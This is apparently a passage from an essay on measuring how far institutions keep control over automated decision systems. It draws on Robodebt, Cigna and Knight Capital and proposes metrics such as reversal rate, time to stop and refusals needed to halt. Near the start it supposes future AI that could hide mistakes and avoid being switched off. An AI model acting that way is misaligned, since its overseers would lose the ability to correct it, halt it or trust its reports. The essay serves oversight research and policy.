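The eight cases are not a random sample. Robodebt, Cigna and Knight have detailed public records because something went wrong and someone investigated. A firm like Optiver, which makes more trades per employee than Knight did, has never had a comparable investigation. We therefore can't infer how common clear losses of control to machines are from the fact that only one of the eight cases involved one.

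The software in the Cigna, Robodebt and Knight cases was also very simple, and could not hide a mistake or try to avoid being switched off. Past cases may be a poor guide to AI that can do both.

A ratio also doesn't measure changes in how decision-makers think. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies what it calls situational disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI. Following an AI's advice isn't necessarily disempowering, but it can be if the person forms a distorted picture of reality or makes value judgements that aren't really their own. An official who approves a policy after reading a misleading AI summary still counts as one decision-maker.

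The paper also suggests how this could spread. Teams of people and AI might outperform people working alone while producing work that fits human values less well, and competition would then favour those teams. None of the eight cases could show this happening, because each covers a single institution or a few similar ones.

### Five measures to report beside the ratio

A reach ratio would be more informative next to five other figures. Institutions could calculate most of them from records they already have.

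| Measure | What to report | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Reviewers' hours divided by the decisions they reviewed | 1.2 seconds at Cigna, which disputes the figure | A slow reviewer may still approve everything |
| Reversal rate | Share of all decisions that somebody overturned | 4% at Cigna, if patients appealed 5% of denials and won 80% of the time | Mistakes that nobody examines don't count |
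| Time to stop | Time from the start of a fault until the activity ends | 45 minutes at Knight | Staff may be unable to stop it, or leaders unwilling |
| Labour outside the payroll | Outside workers, converted to full-time jobs | 139 for Medvi, at an hour per customer | Contractors may have no authority |
| Refusals needed to halt the activity | Smallest number of people who could halt it by withholding work or approval | No number of compliance officers could halt Robodebt | Managers may quickly replace those who refuse |

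The reversal rate is the easiest to misread. If p is the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share that somebody examines and s the share of examined mistakes that the reviewer catches, then

reversal rate = p × c × s

Suppose one insurer gets 10% of its decisions wrong, examines 5% of all its decisions at random and catches 80% of the mistakes it examines. It will reverse 0.4% of its decisions. Another insurer that gets 0.5% wrong, examines every decision and catches 80% of the mistakes will also reverse 0.4%, although the first makes mistakes 20 times as often. For the public to distinguish such cases, an institution has to publish the share of decisions it examines as well as the share it reverses, and test its reviewers with decisions it knows to be wrong.

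The time to stop is also more informative if the institution separately measures how long it takes to notice a fault, to decide what to do and for the decision to take effect. Knight's staff knew of the trouble within minutes but couldn't find the fault, while almost all of Robodebt's delay was in the decision. Waymo's cars continued to block streets after the company had suspended its service. Automatic limits would have helped Knight a great deal, but they would have done little about the Robodebt officials who had heard the warnings and carried on.

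If m of n people must approve an action, it takes n − m + 1 refusals to block it. If a stablecoin issuer required three of five key holders to approve a freeze, for example, three would have to refuse to prevent one. A company should count refusals by staff separately from refusals by owners, because a single owner may be able to halt everything even when the whole workforce can halt nothing. It should also report how long a halt would last, because a strike gives little protection if software can take over the work by the next morning.

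### What existing trackers record

Existing trackers mostly measure AI's influence on society as a whole. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that grew out of concern about gradual disempowerment, collects indicators for the economy, culture and social life, along with related news. A proposed Gradual Disempowerment Index would measure how much agency people lose over time. Society-wide indicators could reveal a shift across thousands of institutions that no single ratio would show. But AI's share of work could rise either because reviewers have given up or because the machines work well under close supervision, and a tracker would need something like the five measures to distinguish the two.

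Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which reports agent hours, reverted code and reading time, is closer to what is needed for a single institution. It would be considerably more useful if it also reported how long it takes to stop a faulty agent and which employees could do so. Robotaxi companies already track some of these measures but keep the most useful figures confidential.

Mowshowitz is sceptical of measurement for a different reason. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues propose a lot of it, and asks what anyone would do after finding a problem. A single institution may have an ordinary remedy. Cigna could have hired more doctors, and Knight could have connected its limit to the router. But Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for a whole economy in which competition rewards every firm that removes its reviewers.
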